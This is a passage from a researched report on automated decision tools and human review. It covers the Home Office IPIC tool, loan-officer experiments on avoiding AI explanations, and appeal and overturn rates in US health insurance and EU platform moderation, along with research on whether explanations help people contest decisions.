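The Home Office disputes that this makes the tool a decision-maker. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because an official still has to enter it in a separate casework system. On this account, IPIC only suggests which cases to work on, and does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain.

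The separate casework system is the Home Office's best point. If accepting a recommendation leads to more data entry, rejecting it is not always harder, and the second step gives the official another chance to notice a mistake. How much that helps depends on whether officials reconsider the case at that stage or only copy the action across. The absence of targets is weaker evidence, because Poland had no published target for acceptances either, and its counsellors accepted nearly everything. The Home Office's statement about targets also doesn't show how many recommendations its officials accept. Without that number and some measure of how often IPIC is wrong, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether the encouragement to reject works.

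In November 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, relying on the department's explanations and user guides. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. It did not test how officials behave or rule on whether their review satisfies data protection law.

Privacy International raised that second question in a complaint filed with the same regulator on 18 August 2025. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may legally count as solely automated. It also alleges that migrants receive no coherent information about what the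 tools do with their data. As of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint gave no outcome.

Requiring officials to give a written reason for overruling a system helps managers check whether they did so out of prejudice. The imbalance comes from requiring reasons only when officials overrule the system, and not when they accept its output. A deployer could instead ask for a short reason for every decision, or for all the overrulings and a random sample of the acceptances, though either would take more of its officials' time.

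### Loan officers who chose not to look

Polish counsellors knew little about how the formula worked. Giving reviewers an explanation could remedy this, but only if they read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) used real money to test whether they would.

People recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender in a study whose plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. They could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. If the researchers drew a participant's response at random, it decided whether the lender approved real $10,000 loans.

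In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. The two percentages probably do not describe the same people, because the study planned to give only about a quarter of participants a choice about the scores.

Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. One group received a fixed 50 cents, and the other received a dollar only if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. When Chan drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, the gap in avoidance rose to about 10 points.

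Chan concludes that participants paid for repayment wilfully avoided learning that the AI marked down women and borrowers who were not white, because knowing it would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. Another possible explanation is that they had no use for the AI's reasons, since they could identify the safer borrower from the prediction alone. To test this, one version of the experiment replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even. The gap between the two pay groups almost disappeared, though it should have remained if explanations had merely been useless for earning the bonus.

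Participants who saw an explanation that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. The explanation could prompt some overrides, but people with money at stake were the least inclined to open it. Participants could also pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. They imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out about the bias, according to Altiorem.

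A second experiment found a reason for neglecting explanations that is unrelated to conscience. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and said how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's verdict. In the institute's example, the AI labels a loan "high risk" and the borrower has a two-year gap in employment. The explanation would show whether the gap caused the label. Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had studied full time for a professional certificate during those two years, so the gap was not a sign of trouble.

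That fact makes the explanation more valuable, because a participant who knows about the certificate needs the explanation to tell whether the gap caused the label. If it did, the AI misread the gap and the participant can discount the warning. Otherwise, the warning still applies. Yet the amount that participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they heard about the certificate. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning.

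This mistake could do harm in a bank. A loan officer who has talked to the applicant and knows why the gap exists is best placed to correct the score. Chan's evidence suggests that the same officer may feel informed enough already and leave the explanation unread. Training could help, since a brief tutorial changed what participants would pay. It is less clear that training would reduce the avoidance in the first experiment, where people had a motive for not knowing. Showing every reviewer the explanation before they decide would address avoidance more directly, although it cannot make anyone think about what they read.

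Chan's participants were not professional loan officers, and their bonuses were tiny. Loan officers have more to gain from a repaid loan, which might strengthen the avoidance, but they also work under discrimination law and know an auditor may read their files, which might weaken it. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Where staff do overrule

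Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagree with their algorithm much more often than the Polish counsellors did. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score between 1 and 20. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that workers had disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. That rate is not strictly comparable with Poland's 0.58%, because the Polish software proposed a specific category, while most Allegheny scores left the decision to the screeners.

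Disagreement in Allegheny seems to have been both common and useful. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, screeners were less likely to follow it, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions and found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

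Requiring a supervisor's approval does not always stop staff from overruling a system, as the screeners' case shows. The main difference from Poland was probably what the screeners knew. They had heard the caller's allegation themselves and could look up the family's history, so they could judge the case without the score. Polish counsellors met the people they were assessing, but only for about five minutes, which they spent collecting the answers the software used to calculate the profile. The screeners were also already responsible for weighing reports when the county added a score, whereas the Polish ministry introduced its tool partly to curb what it saw as subjective decisions by staff.

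Judges have even more independence. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consult a risk assessment when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases and found that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges then drifted back to their earlier habits. This is weaker evidence of careful review than the Allegheny screeners' response to faulty scores, because judges who return to old habits may be ignoring good advice as well as bad.

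Lending seems to produce both kinds of departure. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small business loans, found that officers working with an AI can improve its decisions by using soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that does not fit into a data field, such as an impression from visiting the shop. They can also make its decisions worse when their own interests conflict with the bank's, or when they have more information than they can process.

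## How often the people affected appeal

When a reviewer lets a wrong output through, the person affected is usually the next one with a reason to object. The appeal rate measures how often people do so. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are changed at least partly in the appellant's favour. Most published figures for both rates mix decisions made by software with decisions made by staff, so they are better evidence of how people respond to large organisations than of how they respond to automation.

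American health insurance has the richest data, because federal rules make some insurers report their denials and appeals.

### Claims refused after treatment

Americans who don't get health insurance from an employer or the government can buy it on marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). About 30 states use the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. Insurers selling plans there received 451 million claims in 2024 for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, and denied about 85 million (19%). Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The true number is slightly higher because the government withholds counts below 10.

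Insurers upheld 165,863 of the denials that patients appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives this as 66% of appealed denials, but the printed counts work out at 63%, so insurers overturned between 34% and 37%. Some patients who lose an appeal can take the case to an independent reviewer, and they did so for about 4% of upheld denials.

The 0.3% appeal rate overstates how readily patients accept denials, because many of the 85 million denials gave them nothing to appeal. Of the reasons insurers gave for denials, 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and another 36% were listed as "other". Only 5% concerned medical necessity, meaning that the insurer thought the patient did not need the treatment. Refusing a duplicate bill costs the patient nothing. If a doctor's office files a new claim after a denial instead of resubmitting the old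 one, the original still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one.

The data don't link reasons to individual claims, so nobody can exclude the harmless denials precisely. Medical necessity made up 5% of the reasons for denial. If it also accounted for 5% of denied claims, and every appeal was about it, patients would have appealed about 6% of those denials, which is a rough upper limit.

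### Treatment refused in advance

The marketplace figures exclude requests for prior authorisation, the approval insurers require before doctors give certain treatments. The best data series on these requests covers Medicare Advantage. These private plans serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers changed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019.

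A patient still waiting for an operation has a stronger reason to appeal than one whose insurer rejected a claim after treatment, which may explain much of the difference from the marketplace rate. Help from a doctor's office probably matters too. The count includes appeals by doctors, so it does not show how often patients would appeal on their own.

Insurers vary widely around these averages. Members of Kaiser's plans and their doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser overturned 51% of the refusals it reconsidered, and Centene overturned 95.5%. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, had an appeal rate of 6.4% and an overturn rate of 28.7% in 2022. Its rates also varied by service. People appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals.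 For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of those appeals. A service with few appeals may therefore still have many refusals that would be overturned if people appealed.

A successful appeal does not prove that the insurer misjudged the case on the evidence it had, because the first request may have lacked a required document, as KFF points out. In *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, Potter (2026) cites an Illinois medical group's estimate to Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals it won involved administrative problems such as missing records. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, thinks these denials should never have happened. An insurer could answer that it can't approve a request without the records.

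In March 2026 insurers had to publish a new set of figures under federal rules, covering prior authorisation in 2025. For the first time these included uniform national figures for the marketplace and for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large insurers:

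| Type of plan, 2025 | Standard requests refused | Refusals overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The rules did not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so these figures give an overturn rate without an appeal rate. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

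The Medicare Advantage rates of successful appeals for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers only large insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by the number of members in each plan, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One receives 100 appeals and grants 40, while the other receives 900 and grants 810. Together they granted 85% of appeals, but averaging their rates by membership gives 65%. Real insurers' rates differed by a similar amount in 2025, when Kaiser overturned 40% of appealed refusals and Centene more than 90%.

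The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may be partly because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the plan upholds its refusal on appeal. This does not happen in the other two programmes. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that automatic review encourages plans to look more carefully at the first appeal.

### Half of patients, or one denial in 320

Surveys seem to contradict the claims data. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64 between July and October 2025 for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. About one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of them had appealed, roughly 160 times the rate in the marketplace data.

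Both figures can be right because the survey counts people and the marketplace data count claims. If a patient has six claims refused in a year and appeals one, the survey records one person who was denied and appealed, while the marketplace data record six denials and one appeal.

Denied claims are common. Based on KFF's 2025 marketplace figures, about 14.6 million people had plans in the states that used the federal marketplace. Dividing the 85 million denials of 2024 by that number gives nearly six per person. This is a rough estimate, because the states using the federal marketplace changed between the two years. Yet only 21% of people in a survey recalled any denial, even counting their relatives' denials, so patients evidently don't see most denied claims as refusals.

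Counting appeals per person shrinks the gap between the survey and the insurers' records from a factor of 160 to a factor of about two. In the survey, 8% of people reported a claim denied after treatment, and another 13% reported a refusal of prior authorisation. The marketplace data cover only the first kind of denial. If half of the first group appealed, about four people in every 100 did so, while the insurers' records contain about 1.8 appeals for every 100 people enrolled. The comparison is rough because the survey covers employers' plans as well as the marketplace, and two members of a household may have reported the same denial.

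Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the word "appeal". John, a man in his early sixties who took part in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, lost cover for physiotherapy after a shoulder operation. He planned to appeal by asking the physiotherapist to reword the application and resubmit it. John would call that an appeal, but his insurer might log it as a new request. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal. That figure is not directly comparable either, because "a problem" covers much more than a denial, but the stricter wording may well have led people to leave out phone calls and resubmissions.

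The size of the claim also matters, because people have more reason to fight a large bill and are more likely to remember it. In the Commonwealth Fund's findings on denied claims, more than half of the adults said the original bill was $1,000 or more. In the marketplace data, a refused blood test counts the same as a refused operation.

Forgetting probably also raises the survey's appeal rate. The Fund's earlier survey asked about denials "in the past 12 months" (Gupta, 2024, *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*). Over a year, someone who paid a small bill and moved on is more likely to forget a denial than someone who spent weeks on the phone to an insurer. The survey misses forgotten denials, most of which probably weren't appealed. Neither survey tested this, and measuring the effect would require matching people's answers to their insurers' records.

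The survey and the records match much more closely on outcomes. Among people who challenged a denied claim, 33% told the Commonwealth Fund that the insurer had reduced or cancelled what they owed, close to the 34% to 37% overturn rate in the marketplace data. Among those who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended and a quarter got approval for a different kind of care.

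Social media shows a similar gap between surveys and records. About half of the users in Myers West's survey had appealed, but platforms' own counts, which cover every removal, give much lower rates. The records are more useful for measuring how many decisions people appeal, while surveys better show what people do once they have noticed a decision and minded it.

### Posts and accounts removed by platforms

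The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform, free of charge, about its decisions on their posts and accounts. Users have appealed 165 million such decisions since the law began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not compare this figure with the total number of decisions, so the figure does not give an appeal rate. Such pooled totals also can't be used to check any single platform, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026).

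Individual platforms' reports are more useful. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives counts of actions and complaints in the EU from January to June 2025, from which one can calculate both rates:

| Facebook's action | Number | Share automated | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing content | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5 | 35% |
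| Closing an account | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5 | 23% |
| Showing a post to fewer people, in seven categories | 1.2 million | 100% | 18 | 57% |
| Limiting what a post can earn | 0.9 million | 100% | 5.9 | 36% |

Software took every action counted in the bottom two rows, so they are the closest thing in these series to an appeal rate for automated decisions alone. The stakes are low because the post stays online, and the seven categories exclude fact-checked misinformation and hateful conduct, where staff took some of the decisions. Even so, people who complained about a post's reduced reach won more than half the time.

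All the rates in the table are approximate, because a complaint made in January may concern a post that Facebook removed in December. Meta warns that complaints can even outnumber actions for this reason. Spam, which made up 46% of the removals, also lowers the complaint rate, because users complained about only 3.6% of it. Without spam, the rate for removed content rises from 9.5% to 14.5%. The account closures probably include many fake accounts, whose owners may have little interest in a formal complaint.

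Meta does not say how many complaints were about automated removals, but comparing categories of content gives some indirect evidence. Software made 94% of the removals for adult nudity and sexual activity. Users complained about 14% of these and got 55% of the disputed posts back. Software made only 15% of the removals for bullying and harassment. Users complained about 23% of those and got 17% of the disputed posts back. This fits the idea that software makes more mistakes that are easy to put right. It is not strong evidence, because a reviewer can probably judge whether a picture shows nudity more easily than whether a remark was a joke between friends. Fraud also does not fit the pattern. Software made just over half of the fraud removals, but complaints about them succeeded almost as often as complaints about nudity removals.

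TikTok users complained about either 6% or 9% of the platform's moderation actions in the second half of 2025, depending on which of two official counts of those actions is right. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in that period and reversed 46.2% of the decisions, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tallies the platforms' official filings. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two official counts of actions platforms took on their own initiative in the same six months. The counts should match, but TikTok's transparency report listed 258.7 million actions for breaches of its terms, while its entries in the EU's public database came to 169.2 million. The complaint rate for users whose own posts came down may be even lower, because the law also lets people complain when a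 platform leaves up something they reported.

Overturn rates differ widely between platforms. In the same tally, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, while the online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Some of the difference comes from who complains. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making obviously unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect many weak cases. A high rate is also hard to interpret, since it could result from careless removals or a generous complaints team.

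Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Platforms received 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints they had rejected. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. For the first half of the year, the European Commission gives a figure of 52%, based on closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

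Some of these wins were defaults, in which the user won without anyone examining whether the platform's original decision was right. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, had made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports the centre's explanation that it ruled for the user in some cases because the platform had not sent the disputed content. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that platforms still did not supply the content for review in most disputes about suspended accounts between April 2025 and March 2026.

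### How much of each stream is automated

European law requires platforms to disclose their use of automation, but some of their disclosures contradict each other. Meta put the automated share of Facebook's content removals at 81% in the first half of 2025. In the second half, according to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram again reported extensive automation but marked no entries in the public database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it had usually acted on the day the content appeared. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated, which is broadly consistent with its report.

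The federal insurance data do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so the insurance rates in this section could describe mostly human decisions, mostly automated ones or any mixture. KFF suggests that technology partly explains why insurers typically answer a standard request within about a day, but speed alone is not evidence of whether software or a person made the decision. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as artificial intelligence.

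Meta publishes one error measure for automation alone, the share of automatically actioned content that it later restored. This was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These are shares of all automated actions, including those nobody appealed, so they are not overturn rates and are not comparable with the 35% in the table above. Meta calls the measure approximate because it sometimes restores content for reasons other than a mistake, and some mistakes are never reversed.

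People don't appeal a random sample of decisions, so overturn rates are also a poor guide to how often a system is wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91% worldwide, which implies that about 9% of actions were mistaken. That is far below the 35% overturn rate for the EU complaints, although the two figures cover different periods and regions.

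An appeal rate can only be measured where people have a right to appeal. Unemployed people in Poland had no right to appeal the profiles that job centres assigned them, so there is no appeal rate for them, however many disagreed. Appeal counts also exclude requests for an explanation, such as OQ's letter to SCHUFA.

None of the series records whether people knew that software had made the decision, or whether they had received an explanation before they appealed or accepted the decision, so the rates can't show whether explanations lead to more appeals or better ones.

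### The rates side by side

| Domain and year | Source | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | What the figure cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US marketplace claims, after treatment, 2024 | KFF | 0.3% of in-network denials | 34–37% | How many denials cost the patient anything |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | KFF | 11.5% of full or partial refusals | 80.7% | Whether the insurer misjudged the case or lacked a document |
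| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation, 2022 | KFF | 6.4% of refusals | 28.7% | Anything about the many services that need no prior authorisation |
| Prior authorisation at large US insurers, 2025 | KFF | Insurers need not publish it | 67% Medicare Advantage, 47% Medicaid, 43% marketplace | How many people appealed, and what happened to urgent requests |
| US adults with private insurance, 2025 | Commonwealth Fund | About half of people who recalled a denial | 33% had a bill cut; 30% got the recommended care approved | Denials that people forgot or never noticed |
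| Facebook content removals in the EU, January to June 2025 | Meta | 9.5% | 35% | Whether software or staff had made the disputed decisions |
| Facebook posts shown to fewer people in the EU, seven fully automated categories, January to June 2025 | Meta | 18% | 57% | How people respond when more is at stake |
| TikTok in the EU, July to December 2025 | *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* for complaints, Trujillo and colleagues for actions | 6% or 9% | 46.2% | Which of TikTok's two totals is right |
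| Independent disputes with large platforms in the EU, July to December 2025 | *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* | About 1 per 1,800 rejected complaints | 85.5% | How many users won by default |

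## Why most people do not object, and what an explanation changes

Objecting takes time and may achieve nothing, so someone who disagrees with a decision can still have a sensible reason to leave it alone. A simple economic model describes the choice. A person objects when

believed chance of success × stake > cost of objecting

The stake is what the person would gain by winning, and the cost is the time, fees and worry of objecting. The chance is the person's own estimate of how likely they are to win, which may be far from the truth.

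### A $200 claim

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a patient's $200 claim. She expects an appeal to take three hours and values her time at $30 an hour, so appealing would cost her $90. She believes she has a 40% chance of winning, so the appeal seems worth only 0.4 × $200 = $80, and she pays the bill. Her actual chance is 80%, which makes the appeal worth $160. By not appealing, she gave up an expected gain of $70.

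She would have appealed if she had thought her chance of winning was above 45%, if the appeal had cost less than $80, or if the claim had been larger than $225. The size of the claim is fixed, so getting more people in her position to appeal requires correcting their beliefs about their chances or lowering the cost of an appeal.

If 1,000 patients reason as she does, nobody appeals, although about 800 of them would have won. Together they give up $160,000 and save time worth $90,000. The insurer records 1,000 refusals and no complaints. The patients' mistaken belief can last for years, because people learn the true odds only by appealing or by hearing from someone who has.

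The 80% in this example is close to the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage, but patients who don't appeal may have weaker cases than those who do.

The model also leaves out people who object on principle. OQ spent years in court over a 5,000-euro loan, which makes little sense as a use of her time. The model works better for the much larger group who consider appealing and decide not to.

### Not knowing that an appeal is possible

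In two American surveys, the most common reason for not appealing was uncertainty about the right to appeal. Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*, a news report on one of the surveys, states that among people who did not appeal a denied claim in 2025, 56% were unsure whether they had the right and 34% did not know whom to contact. It also reports that 55% thought an appeal "would make a difference". This is probably a misprint, since the Commonwealth Fund writes that many people thought an appeal would make no difference.

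Gupta found much the same in 2023 among people who did not challenge a bill they thought their insurance should have covered. Of these, 54% were unsure of their right to challenge it and 25% did not know whom to contact. In addition, 25% said they had no time, and 29% said the amount was too small to be worth the trouble. People could give more than one reason.

This doubt is mostly mistaken, because nearly all privately insured Americans can ask their insurer to reconsider a denial. They have more reason to be unsure about independent review, the next stage, because federal rules limit it to denials based on medical necessity.

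A patient may also put her chance of success at 40% when it is really 80% because she doubts her right to appeal. If she knows that 80% of appeals succeed but is only half sure that she is allowed to appeal, she will estimate her chance at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In that case, telling her the success rate would not change her estimate, but one clear sentence about her right to appeal would double it and make the appeal worthwhile.

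The model does not apply at all to people who never learned of a decision, and the surveys could not count them.

### Effort, delay and the fear of debt

A patient often can't tell in advance how much work an appeal will take. Sally, who took part in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, had been told that her insurer would cover a breast ultrasound, but it then refused to pay. When she appealed, staff passed her from one person to another and took two or three days to return her messages. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, said he asked eight people the same question about a genetic test and got eight different answers. People who have been through this, or heard about it from a friend, may expect an appeal to take far more than three hours.

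Appeals are also slow. Among people who had challenged a denied claim and received an answer, more than 60% had waited at least a month. For refusals of prior authorisation, nearly 80% had waited two weeks or more. Waiting makes objecting more of a burden, and it can also reduce the benefit of winning, since late treatment may do less good. Of the people refused prior authorisation, 41% said the refusal delayed care and 28% said a health problem got worse. Some patients with more at stake than most pay for the treatment themselves because they can't wait.

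Patients also depend on organisations that can hurt them while the appeal is pending. Some people in the focus groups said their doctor's office had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors before the insurer had decided. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for laboratory tests he didn't think he should have to pay for, partly because he was afraid the dispute might damage his credit.

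Such fears can deter people more than the time an appeal takes. If the patient with the $200 claim sees a 5% risk that appealing will lead to a credit problem costing her $1,000, the expected cost of appealing rises by $50, from $90 to $140. Even if she knew that her true chance of winning was 80%, her expected gain from appealing would be only $20.

Here the threat came from the doctor's office, although the insurer had made the decision. People are probably deterred more strongly when they depend on the deployer itself and it will make decisions about them again. An unemployed person may have to face the same counsellor next month, and a driver may get all of her work from one app. There is less direct evidence for this, partly because people who fear an organisation are unlikely to tell it so.

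### Agreement, and who is least likely to object

Agreement with the decision explains little of the silence in the surveys, though some people do stay silent for that reason. Gupta asked only people who already thought the bill was wrong. In the later survey, nearly nine in ten people who had experienced a denial blamed their insurer for it, which suggests few had accepted it as fair.

People probably agree more often with the many denials that the surveys did not cover, such as refusals of duplicate bills. The reasons people give in surveys explain why those who minded a decision did not appeal it, but they are little evidence about unappealed denials as a whole.

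A lack of knowledge, help and the ability to wait probably discourages poorer people from objecting, even though they have stronger financial reasons to object than richer people. The same $200 matters more to them, and they lose less in wages for each hour they spend. But a salaried employee can spend an hour on hold at her desk, while a warehouse worker may have to give up part of a shift. A person with savings can also leave a disputed bill unpaid with less fear of a debt collector.

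People are probably least likely to object when they have lost a small sum, doubt that they are allowed to appeal, have lost similar disputes before and know nobody who could help them. This is an inference from the reasons people give, and the surveys do not rank groups this way. Small losses matter for automated decisions because a system can make the same small mistake thousands of times, so the total harm may be large even when each person's loss is too small to be worth an appeal.

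### Which way an explanation pushes

An explanation can make someone more likely to object. If the insurer explains that it refused the $200 claim because there was no referral, and the patient has the referral, she may raise her estimate of her chance of winning from 40% to 90%. Appealing also takes less effort because she knows exactly what to send.

An explanation can also show her that the insurer was right, in which case not objecting saves everyone time. The concern is that it might calm her without giving her any information about her case.

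*Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of this from a field experiment with an online shopping platform. The platform's algorithm blocked purchases by buyers it classified as not having enough money in their accounts. The usual message gave unspecified "customer-related issues" as the reason. For one in seven blocked purchases, the researchers added a sentence to the message: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

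The experiment covered 16,399 blocked purchases, averaging about $164 each. *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by members of the research team, reports that every customer who got the usual message contacted customer support. Customers who got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact support, which comes to roughly 170 fewer enquiries across the group's 2,300 or so purchases. Their enquiries also took nearly two hours less to resolve.

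The extra sentence gave the algorithm's purpose but no reason for the individual refusal, so it applied equally to a customer with an empty account and to one whose balance the algorithm had got wrong. If it made both kinds of customer less likely to get in touch, some mistaken refusals went unchallenged.

The results do not fully support that pessimistic reading. Customers who saw the sentence completed their purchases about as often as the others, so contacting support less did not noticeably reduce their chance of completing a purchase. The words "financial well-being" may also have suggested that money was the problem, which "customer-related issues" did not, and some customers may simply have topped up their accounts. INSEAD Knowledge does not separate mistaken refusals from sound ones, and without that comparison it is unclear whether the sentence did any harm.

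The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings either. More than nine in ten customers still contacted support after reading the sentence, while patients appeal 0.3% of denied claims. Asking a shop what went wrong is also much easier than filing an appeal.

Laboratory experiments by the same team suggest that the effect depends on what the explanation contains and whether people can act on it. Participants failed a visual perception test. Those who learned where they had gone wrong were more satisfied and more likely to try again than those who got a general statement of purpose or no explanation. When participants could not try again, the specific and general explanations satisfied them equally.

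In another experiment, the researchers surprised participants with extra questions. Some participants read that the researchers had singled them out to get more work without extra pay. They were still more satisfied than people who got no explanation. Tomaino and colleagues also found that people saw explanations of an algorithm's purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A deployer that tests its refusal letters by asking whether customers are satisfied could therefore end up with a letter that hides its mistakes.

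The researchers acknowledge that their findings could give secretive companies a way around transparency. They also point out that a company can explain its purpose even when nobody can explain how its algorithm works. A statement of purpose is more courteous than no reason, but it gives a customer who was wrongly refused nothing to dispute.

### Why a true explanation may not help a challenge

Even a specific and accurate explanation can be useless for contesting a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) show this for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result (for example, "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher").

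This sentence is useful for recourse, but someone who thinks the refusal was wrong usually needs a different one. A woman trying to show discrimination would want to know whether the bank would have approved her loan if she had been a man or ten years younger. Applicants can't change their sex or age, so explanations designed to give useful advice leave them out.

A single refusal also has many true counterfactuals. An applicant might have got the job if he had gained another year's experience, scored higher on a personality test, or been white. A deployer that chooses which one to disclose can pick the least embarrassing. Disclosing all of them soon becomes impractical. If the law forbids a deployer to use two characteristics, such as race and sex, there are three changes to check: race alone, sex alone, and both together. With five characteristics there are 31, even if each has only one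 alternative value.

Huang and Grote also describe Aisha, an imaginary mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level, she can work out that hers is already below it and spot the mistake. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which is also true but would not help her find the mistake. Showing her the figures the bank used would be simpler and more reliable.

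Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. This seems absurd, and she may conclude that the model is faulty. They prove that even if her intuition is correct, she has established only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to hers. The refusal in her own case could still be right. Since most models make some errors, the bank can accept her point and keep its decision.

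They argue that stronger grounds for reversal come from wrong inputs, from facts that the model did not consider, and from disagreement between models that are equally good. The last of these is the least familiar. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about an individual. Suppose 100 such models exist, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever answer the data really support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. If the bank has no reason to prefer its own model to the others, the chance of an error is at least

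min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

This argument assumes that the bank's information about her is correct. It is a good reason to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, because most of the equally good models would still refuse her. Incorrect information is a much stronger reason for reversal. If the bank recorded her debts as $40,000 instead of $4,000, and its own model approves her with the right figure, it can hardly defend the refusal while still relying on the model.

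### One success in eleven

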